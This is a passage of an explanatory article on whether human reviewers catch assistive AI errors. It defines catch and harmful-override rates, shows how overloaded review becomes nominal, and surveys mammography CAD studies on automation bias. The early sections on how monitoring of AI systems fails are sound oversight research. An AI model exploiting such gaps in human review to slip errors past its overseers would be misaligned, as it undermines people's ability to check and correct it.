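# Does human review catch the errors of assistive AI systems?

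## What does it mean for a reviewer to catch an AI's error?

In human review of an AI system, a person checks the system's output and can change it before anyone relies on it. For example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray on which software has highlighted suspicious spots. A programmer reads code that an AI wrote, or approves or rejects a command before the AI runs it. Such review is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems built on AI agents (programs that use tools to work through tasks with many steps) and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

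A reviewer may approve an AI's wrong output or change a correct one to a wrong one, so we need two numbers to describe how well review works. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The harmful override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

An organisation that only keeps a log of corrections can't tell how often its AI makes errors or what share of them reviewers catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives a formula in which the institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect, and the rest go out unseen. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones. The log shows 200 errors, and 300 escape. If the reviewers get tired and catch only 20%, the log shows 100 errors and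 400 escape, so the AI appears to have improved even though its error rate is the same.

Counting the errors that reviewers miss requires a separate way of finding out what was true. Breast cancer screening has biopsies and years of follow-up for this, so its record is unusually informative about human review in general.

### Forms of review

In the strictest form of review, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Mammography works this way, and so do coding agents that send the user a permission request before running a command.

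In a looser form of review, a person watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits this job into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is a signal detection task in which the overseer has to pick out a few signs of trouble from a lot of normal activity, and can miss a sign or raise a false alarm. Intervention requires the authority, means and time to stop or change what the system is doing, so a person can be good at one of these tasks but unable to do the other.

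Reviewers with unlimited time can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had rated teaching videos checked an AI judge's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). A catch rate should therefore count how often the final decision improves, not how often reviewers object.

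The form of review that takes the least work is checking a sample of outputs. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it catches few errors, because it misses all those outside the sample. If reviewers look at one output in ten and catch 40% of the errors there, they catch 4% of all errors. Reviewing doubtful outputs catches more errors than reviewing a random sample, but it is hard to guess from a system's accuracy how much review it will then need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

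Full review can turn into partial review without anyone deciding that it should. A team with 40 hours a week for reviewing can properly review 240 outputs that need ten minutes each. If 600 arrive in a week, either 360 go unread or each one gets four minutes, and the catch rate falls in both cases. *Flow-by-Flow* calls oversight "nominal" once this shortage persists.

### How readers judge a mammogram

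A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for one every three years from age 50 up to 71. It screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). A person reading these images therefore sees about 110 women without a detected cancer for every woman with one.

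The reader is the person who interprets the images, either a radiologist or someone else with the training. The reader decides whether the woman goes back to routine screening or is called in for further tests (recall). Under the English guidance for readers, *Breast screening*, two readers must judge every mammogram (double reading), and the second may do so without knowing what the first decided. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides (arbitration). The guidance notes that arbitrators cannot find additional cancers and can only reduce unnecessary recalls. This makes sense, since a cancer that both readers passed as normal will not usually reach them. Double reading does find more cancers. ecancer's *Computer detection for mammograms* (2008) put the increase at 4 to 14% and reported that double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries.

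Further tests, ending in a biopsy if suspicion remains, show whether the reader was right to recall a woman, but only time can show whether a normal result was right. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one. About 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop one within the three years before the next screen, according to Public Health England's *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*. Most of these cancers grew after the screen, so not all of them are reader errors. To sort them, the programme compares the old mammogram with the images from the time of diagnosis, as *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* describes.

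Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers recall, and specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom they do not recall. Sensitivity depends heavily on how long the researchers follow the women after screening. In older British figures from the Institute of Cancer Research's *First National Data on Breast Cancers that Occur Between Screenings*, screening found 6.04 cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers added 0.55 per 1,000 in the first year after a normal screen, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. Sensitivity is therefore about 92% with one year of follow-up and about 68% with three. The shorter period leaves out some cancers that the readers overlooked, and the longer one counts as misses some cancers that were not there at screening, so neither figure is the true sensitivity. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods are not comparable.

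Software entered this process in 1998 with computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD marks areas of the image that might be cancer, and the reader then decides what they are. It can fail by leaving a cancer unmarked or by marking something harmless. Its designers meant the marks only to draw attention, but Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe readers who also used them as verdicts.

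### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims that "human plus AI works" can rest on comparing people who have the AI's help either with people who don't or with the AI on its own. Neither comparison measures the catch rate, which concerns only the cases where the AI was wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses two experiments that show how far the answers can diverge. In the first, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone they were right 55% of the time, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and participants who saw the AI's prediction were right 69% of the time. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but left them 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the second, which used the same set-up with photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI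 alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so the combination was more accurate than either alone.

The three percentages for the hotel reviews are not enough to work out the catch rate. In 100 reviews, the AI was wrong about 27 and the people using it were wrong about 31. They might have caught none of the AI's errors and changed 4 correct answers to wrong ones, or caught 9 errors and changed 13 correct answers. The bird figures are more helpful because they give a minimum. The AI made 27 errors and the people using it made 10, so they must have caught at least 17 of the AI's errors.

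Across many experiments, the average result is closer to the hotel pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (a statistic called Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Their newer, largely automated analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds nearly the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. In both analyses, results vary a great deal between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis include a score for the AI alone. Most studies in this literature can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI.

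In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, review works worst where the AI is most capable. But a reviewer may be there to catch the one error in a thousand that would be a disaster, and catching it would barely affect average accuracy.

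### The arithmetic of review

The two rates combine simply. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and s the harmful override rate. After review, the wrong outputs are the AI's errors that the reviewer let through plus the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled:

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more than they break, that is, if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·s.

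Take a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors and spoils only 2% of its correct outputs. That sounds like a decent reviewer. (The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.) Per 1,000 outputs:

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Caught | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

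If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, review reduces the error rate by about a third. If it is wrong 5% of the time, review only reduces the error rate to 4.9%, because the reviewer introduces almost as many errors as they correct. If it is wrong 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 2.6%, so the organisation would have fewer errors without it. The break-even error rate is s/(c + s), here about 4.8%, where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects and s is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong.

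Correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of harmful overrides can introduce many errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, review reduces errors only when the catch rate is more than 99 times the harmful override rate. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors could wrongly change only about 4 in 1,000 correct outputs before review stopped helping. If every objection by the *EduPanel* experts had replaced the AI's answer, turning wrong outputs right and right ones wrong, their 44% catch rate and 10% harmful override rate would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

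A reviewer who never overrides the AI does no harm, but has a catch rate of zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes treating a lack of overrides as a warning sign, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The same paper recommends planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds. This is about the only way to measure a catch rate when the correct answers would not otherwise become known.

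Errors in practice rarely do equal harm, although they have all counted the same so far. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer catches 4 errors and spoils about 20 correct outputs. The review is still worth having if each AI error does more than five times as much harm as each spoiled output. This is often the case with permission requests. Refusing a harmless command delays the programmer by a minute, while approving a command that deletes a database may delay them by weeks. But spoiling a correct output can also be the more harmful mistake, as when an AI correctly flags a cancer and the reader dismisses it.

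Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which a full check takes nine lookups of 3 minutes each and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every draft then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). This threshold assumes that the check catches every error, as nine lookups did in the paper's experiment, where the reviewers were AI models. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the threshold would be 11.25%, even if they never introduced new ones.

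### Human and machine as one system

The formula above is older than the current wave of AI. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, came to mammography from reliability engineering, where the usual question is how often a machine fails when it is built from parts that can each fail. They treated the reader and the CAD software as two parts of one system. The system fails on a cancer when the reader does not recall the woman, and the chance of that is

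P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | software fails) × P(software fails) + P(reader fails | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds)

where the bar means "given that". For women with cancer, this is the review formula in other letters: the software's failure rate is e, the reader's failure rate after a software failure is 1 − c, and the reader's failure rate after a software success is s.

One consequence is that even perfect software would leave the errors readers make when the software is right. Strigini and colleagues give an example, again with made-up but realistic numbers. Nine cancers in ten are "easy". The software misses 7% of these, and the reader misses 18% of the ones the software missed and 14% of the ones it caught. The remaining tenth are "difficult". The software misses 41% of these, and the reader misses 90% of the ones the software missed and 40% of the ones it caught. Overall,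 the reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times more reliable on the easy cases lowers this to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. With flawless software it would still be 16.6%.

Improving the software on easy cases achieves so little because the reader does almost as well on them without its help. The benefit of an improvement depends on how much a correct output changes the reader's chance of success, multiplied by how often the software currently fails to provide one. This assumes that readers behave the same way after the software changes. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may not, since people might pay less attention to a machine they have found reliable.

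### Why two checkers are seldom independent

A reviewer's value depends on how many of the AI's misses the person catches. Suppose, again for illustration, that the AI misses 10% of problems, the person misses 20%, and the person acts on everything the AI finds. Multiplying the two rates suggests that together they miss 2%, but this is correct only if the person also misses 20% of the cases the AI missed. Those cases are not a random selection, so the person's miss rate on them may differ. If the person misses 50% of them, the pair misses 5% of all problems. If the person misses 80% of them, the pair misses 8%, and the reviewer has removed only a fifth of the AI's misses. Strigini and colleagues express the gap between the multiplied figure and the real one as a covariance, which measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cases.

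One cause is that the same cases can be hard for both people and AI, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, could isolate this cause because they had data from a trial in which 50 readers judged 60 cancers both with and without marks from CAD software. Without the marks, readers failed to recall the woman in 741 of 2,994 readings. Of those failures, 427 (58%) were on cancers that the software also got wrong, so it was least useful where readers most needed help. The readers had not seen the software's output when they made these decisions, so it cannot have misled them.

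The other cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers studying pilots in flight simulators divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking a cancer that the software did not mark. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. Newer systems produce the same tendency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably.

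Laziness does not explain all of this. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, object to the word "over-reliance" because it can hide the actual causes and so lead to the wrong remedy. If good software leaves an area unmarked, that is some evidence that the area is harmless. A reader has reason to use that evidence, but giving it the right weight is hard.

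The two causes need different remedies. Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's may reduce deference, but it does nothing about shared difficulty. Software that is good at the cases people get wrong would help more with that, even if it is no better on average. Shared difficulty is worst when people cannot reliably judge the AI's work, however carefully they look. Research on supervising AI in that situation is called scalable oversight, and much of it uses other AI systems as checkers. Two AI systems can also miss the same errors, so multiplying their error rates is no safer.

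## Did computer marks on mammograms help radiologists find more cancers?

Computer marks mostly did not help radiologists find more cancers, at least with the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software that American clinics adopted from 1998 onwards. CAD did well in laboratory tests, but in clinics, radiologists who used it found about as many cancers per thousand women as those who did not. In the early years, radiologists who used CAD also recalled more healthy women for further tests.

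### How CAD spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Three years later, radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans over 65, raised its payment for CAD, and use climbed quickly. Applied Radiology's *Why CAD is here to stay* reports that use rose from 39% of screening mammograms in 2004 to 74% in 2008 (the 2008 figure is for Medicare patients). By the time the largest study of CAD's results appeared in 2015, NEJM Journal Watch put its use at more than 90% of all US mammograms.

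Medicare was then paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year. Clinics received the fee whether or not the marks changed a radiologist's decision. The switch from film to digital images in the same years probably also helped CAD spread, because clinics no longer had to scan each film for the software. Many radiologists also came to like CAD, and some told Applied Radiology that they would not read mammograms without it.

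Some early evidence was encouraging. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports that two Texas radiologists, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey, screened 12,860 women over a year and found almost 20% more cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD). They judged each mammogram unaided, then looked at the computer's marks and judged it again. But a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less thoroughly the first time, and the software then gets credit for cancers that a full unaided search would have found.

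### What the software marked

Engineers of this period chose by hand which image features the software measured, such as the shape or texture of a bright area, and used machine learning only to sort the results, as *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains. The software used one kind of mark for microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, and another for masses, dense areas and distortions. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, an evidence review by Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), reports that CAD marked 98 to 99% of the cancers that appear as microcalcifications. Only 15 to 20% of cancers detected by screening appear that way. For other cancers, the figure was usually 75 to 89%, and sometimes as low as 50%.

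At this sensitivity, CAD made about two false marks per examination. Among 1,000 women, that means about 2,000 false marks and perhaps five true ones, most of them on cancers that the reader would have noticed anyway. In the most optimistic estimates, CAD helped readers find a fifth more cancers, or roughly one extra per 1,000 women. Constance Lehman, a radiologist in Seattle, and her colleagues calculated that a reader would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that one extra cancer. A reader who acted on every mark would recall most of the women screened, so readers had to dismiss almost all the marks.

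### Two large American studies

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a 2007 study that linked 429,345 mammograms, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, to cancer registries. A cancer counted as missed if a woman with a normal result received a diagnosis within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during the study, so the team could compare those facilities' results before and after.

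Lehman's team published a larger study in 2015, covering 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Its 271 radiologists read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without it. The team again followed the women for up to a year and counted 3,159 cancers.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
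| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

After Fenton's seven facilities adopted CAD, readers recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, but they found hardly any more cancers. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. If each extra recall came from one false mark, readers wrongly accepted about 31 of every 2,000 false marks. They dismissed more than 98% of the false marks, but the few they accepted were enough to raise the biopsy rate by about a fifth.

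Before CAD, the seven facilities had better specificity than the 36 that never adopted it (90.2% against 89.2%), and afterwards they had worse. They therefore did not simply move towards the average, though their specificity might have changed for reasons other than CAD. The rise in sensitivity is much less certain, because only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. The true sensitivity with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. Fenton's team estimated that settling the matter would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

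Lehman's study was nearly that large, and both the extra recalls and any sign of a gain in sensitivity had disappeared. Sensitivity was 2 points higher without CAD, but that difference could easily be chance. After adjusting for differences between the women, Lehman's team estimated that the effect of CAD on the number of cancers found was between a 16% drop and a 15% rise. That range rules out the 20% improvement that optimists expected, but not one of 5 or 10%.

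Better images and radiologists' greater experience with CAD may help explain why the extra recalls disappeared. Radiologists may also have learned to pay less attention to marks in general, which would spare healthy women unnecessary recalls but lose the benefit of marks on real cancers. Neither study recorded what readers did with individual marks, so this is a guess.

Readers with CAD did find more of one condition, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Lehman's team counted 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without. This fits the software's strength at detecting microcalcifications, a common sign of DCIS. It is unclear how much the women benefited, because DCIS "progresses slowly, if at all", as Fenton told The ASCO Post after a later study of Medicare patients. That study also linked CAD to more DCIS, more early invasive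 cancers and more unnecessary tests.

### Did CAD make some radiologists worse?

The most worrying result in Lehman's study is that 107 radiologists who sometimes worked with CAD and sometimes without it had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They recalled five women with cancer for each one they missed when they used CAD, compared with nearly nine when they didn't. After adjustment, the odds with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves is a strength of the analysis because it removes differences in skill. A plausible explanation for the result is that the radiologists took unmarked areas to be safe, which experiments with deliberately wrong output have shown readers can do.

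Lehman's team nevertheless urged caution in interpreting this subgroup analysis. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. The radiologists missed around 24 of these, and about 15 more misses would have eliminated the difference.

The mammograms were also not assigned to CAD at random. Lehman's team acknowledged that radiologists may have used it more on difficult images. Across the whole study, 73% of the examinations with CAD were of women who had last had a mammogram a year earlier, compared with 58% of the examinations without it. Cancers are harder to find in these women because the obvious ones were already found at the last screening. In Fenton's data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those screened 21 to 27 months earlier. Lehman's team adjusted for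 this, but adjustments are seldom perfect. The evidence that CAD brought no large benefit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

### Could the studies have missed a benefit?

Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists who commented on Fenton's 2007 study rejected its findings, though prominent ones agreed that colleagues were misusing CAD. Critics pointed out that radiologists had read only 7% of the mammograms with CAD, that different radiologists worked with and without it, and that those with CAD had little time to get used to it.

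These were fair objections in 2007, but they weakened as more data came in. Leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD had barely changed Fenton's results. His team then analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states and again found lower specificity and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results of Lehman's team either.

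The defenders' best evidence came from Matthew Gromet, who ran breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina. The practice had two people read every mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one reader with CAD. Gromet compared 231,221 mammograms from before and after, all read by the same nine radiologists, who had far more experience with CAD than Fenton's. Yee gives the results, from which the last column follows by dividing the cancers found by the sensitivity:

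| | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Implied total of known cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 5.06 |
| After the second reader | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 5.07 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 4.65 |

Readers with CAD found only 2% more cancers than first readers without it, although measured sensitivity was 9 points higher, at 90.4% compared with 81.4%. Most of that difference comes from the smaller number of known cancers in the CAD years. A likely reason is that the second reader had been finding cancers the first reader missed. Once the practice dropped the second reader, an overlooked cancer counted as a miss only if it came to light later, and Azavedo and colleagues note that the length of follow-up is unclear. They rated the study's quality as low.

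Another defence of CAD is that sensitivity can understate its benefit. Robert Nishikawa, a radiology professor, told Radiology Today that one has to think carefully about how CAD is supposed to work before interpreting the results. If unaided readers find four cancers in 1,000 women and a fifth appears within the year, their sensitivity is 80%. If CAD helps them find one more, which would otherwise have stayed hidden for two years, they find five out of six. Their sensitivity rises only to 83%, although they have found a quarter more cancers. The detection rate would show the improvement at first, but it would fall back in later screening rounds because the cancers found early with CAD would no longer be there to find.

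If CAD helped radiologists find cancers earlier, women screened with it should have smaller and less advanced cancers. In the 1.6 million mammograms, Fenton's team found no difference in the size or stage of invasive cancers or in their spread to the lymph nodes. The Medicare study is more favourable because it found more early invasive cancers with CAD. CAD may therefore have a small benefit, but hardly enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it.

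### One reader with CAD against two readers

The CADET II trial in England tested whether CAD could replace the second reader (Gilbert et al., 2008, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*). It randomised 31,057 women at three centres. For 28 of every 30 women, two people read the mammograms and a single reader separately read the same mammograms with CAD. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and single reading with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, so replacing the second reader saved one reader's time but led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women.

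This is the most natural result for CAD's supporters to cite, and it comes from a randomised trial, whereas the American studies were observational. But no group in the trial had a single reader without CAD, so nobody can say how much the marks contributed. Double reading usually finds more cancers than single reading, so the tie suggests that CAD helped. However, the 27 readers all had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so they might have done nearly as well alone.

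The 87% figures must overstate the sensitivity of both methods, because the total of 227 cancers leaves out those that both methods missed. According to Azavedo and colleagues, both methods found 170 of the 227. Only double reading found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found the remaining 28. The figures can still be used to compare the two methods with each other, but not with Lehman's 85%.

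Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, put the two kinds of help on a common footing by comparing each with a single unaided reader. They pooled ten studies of CAD and seventeen of double reading. The figures are 95% confidence intervals for the change in the odds, which for events this uncommon is close to the change in the rate:

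| Added to a single reader | Cancers found | Women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAD | 4% fewer to 13% more | 9% to 12% more |
| Second reader with arbitration | 2% to 15% more | 4% to 8% fewer |

Taylor and Potts saw "strong grounds" for preferring a second reader with arbitration. The recall results clearly support that preference, although they varied a lot between studies. The two ranges for cancer detection overlap almost entirely, so the analysis does not show that a second reader finds more cancers than CAD does. People have the advantage in settling disagreements, because CAD adds suspicions that a single reader has to deal with alone.

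Other reviewers of much the same literature judged CAD more favourably. DOTmed reported on an analysis of seven studies covering 392,015 women by the ECRI Institute, which evaluates medical technology. ECRI's Meredith Noble said that CAD does catch some cancers that a single radiologist would have missed. Robyn Birdwell, a Boston radiologist, also argued that most of the clinical evidence favoured CAD, according to Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*. These conclusions don't really conflict with the less favourable ones, because marks can help radiologists find some cancers they would have missed while hardly changing the total. This can happen if there are few such cancers, or if radiologists using CAD miss others that they would have found alone.

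### Why good laboratory results did not carry over

Laboratory tests measured how many cancers CAD marked, but a mark helps only if a reader acts on it. An American laboratory study had estimated that CAD could prevent 77% of readers' misses, which would have raised their sensitivity by about 16 percentage points. Alberdi and colleagues similarly calculated that sensitivity in the British trial with 50 readers would have risen by 10.5 percentage points if the readers had recalled every cancer that CAD marked correctly and lost none of those they had found unaided.

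On cancers that CAD had marked correctly, readers changed from a wrong decision to a right one 147 times and from right to wrong 113 times. On cancers that CAD had missed or marked in the wrong place, they improved 73 times and got worse 89 times. The net gain was 18 correct decisions out of nearly 3,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Many of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, since readers do not always judge a difficult image the same way twice. But readers also dismissed correct marks because they could not tell them from false ones. Taylor, Champness and colleagues, who ran the trial, suggested a related reason in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*: a mark does not help the reader decide whether an area is cancer.

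Laboratory collections also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than clinics see. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including the earlier, supposedly normal mammograms of 31 women who later developed interval cancers. CAD placed 340 marks and correctly marked 16 of the cancers, so about one mark in 20 was on a cancer. In a clinic, the rate was about one in 400. Radiologists who have learned from experience that marks are almost always false have good reason to dismiss them.

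Extra recalls also seem more worthwhile when many of the women in a study have cancer. With CAD, the 19 radiologists recalled women in 42% of the readings that showed a cancer, up from 32%. They also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. That looks like a reasonable trade in a collection where a quarter of the women have cancer. But if the same shifts occurred among 2,000 women of whom ten had cancer, readers would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women. That is close to the 157 recalls per additional cancer that Fenton's team estimated from real clinics.

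Elmore and Carney raised this problem in a 2004 editorial, *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*. The FDA had approved CAD based on tests with old mammograms and an unnaturally large share of cancers, and they urged researchers to keep studying such devices after approval. By the time Lehman's results came out eleven years later, CAD was used on nearly every American mammogram.

### What became of CAD

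In an editorial responding to Lehman's results, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD, Imaging Technology News reported in 2015. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that early enthusiasm gave way to an acceptance that traditional CAD improved readers' performance little or not at all. Developers turned to deep learning, in which a neural network learns what to look for from the images. These systems have done better in trials, and they can score how suspicious a whole mammogram is, whereas CAD only marked places on it.

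## What do readers do when the machine is wrong?

When software misses a cancer, readers using it are more likely to miss that cancer than readers working unaided. When it marks something harmless, experienced readers usually do no worse than they would alone. The evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers filled a test set with the machine's errors. In clinics those errors are too rare to study separately, and their effect doesn't show in an average over thousands of mammograms.

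### The same 60 cases with and without CAD

The British trial with 50 readers contained only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed. To study more of these errors, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that CAD had got wrong. It had marked only harmless areas on 11 of these and nothing at all on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial then judged the new set with CAD. The researchers made the set look like the old ones so that the readers would not notice how much worse the software was doing.

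These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers in the trial, also using CAD, had recalled 76%. CAD may have misled them, or the cases may just have been very hard. To find out, the researchers had 19 other readers read the same films without CAD. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
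| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The readers in the right-hand column never saw the software's output, so their results show how hard the cases were. They recalled 90% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. That 44-point gap arises because the cancers that were hard for the software were also hard for readers. Readers who saw the output recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers. Difficulty cannot explain this further drop, because the cancers are the same in both columns. These readers seem to have deferred to the software when it marked nothing.

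Across both kinds of software error, readers using CAD recalled 39% of the cancers that the software got wrong. Unaided readers recalled 57% of the same cancers, so readers would have caught more of the software's errors without seeing its output.

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers showed six senior readers where each cancer was and asked how many colleagues would recall it. Based on their answers, the team excluded six cancers as probably invisible, four of which CAD had not marked. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without. The gap is nearly as large as before, but it is now based on only five cancers.

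Six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one of the probably invisible cancers and four recalled another, but none of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either. The unaided readers had most likely noticed something else on the film. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a later study of the trial's paper records, found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a harmless area. A group of readers that recalls more women for any reason will therefore seem better at finding difficult cancers.

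The two groups may well have differed in this way. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (81% against 90%), which missing marks cannot explain. That gap may be due to chance. But 12 of the 20 readers in the first group were radiologists, against 6 of the 19 in the second, and nobody assigned readers at random, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first study's results. If differences between the groups caused 9 points of every gap, CAD's errors would account for 16 points on the unmarked cancers and only 4 on those with marks in the wrong place. Subtracting percentages is crude, but it suggests that the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

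The original trial was better controlled, with the same readers working with and without CAD in random order, and it also found a loss, but a much smaller one. On the cancers that CAD got wrong, readers using it made a net 16 fewer correct decisions in about 750, a loss of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the follow-up. The trial had very few cancers with no marks at all, which may explain part of the difference.

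Readers did not seem to notice that the software had become worse. Ten of the 20 who used CAD in the follow-up filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial, but it had actually missed about twice that share. Five found its marks more useful than before, because they saw fewer distracting ones.

### Did CAD hurt the best readers most?

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to see whether an average effect of almost zero concealed effects in opposite directions. They scored each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and one who never errs scores 1. They scored a cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it.

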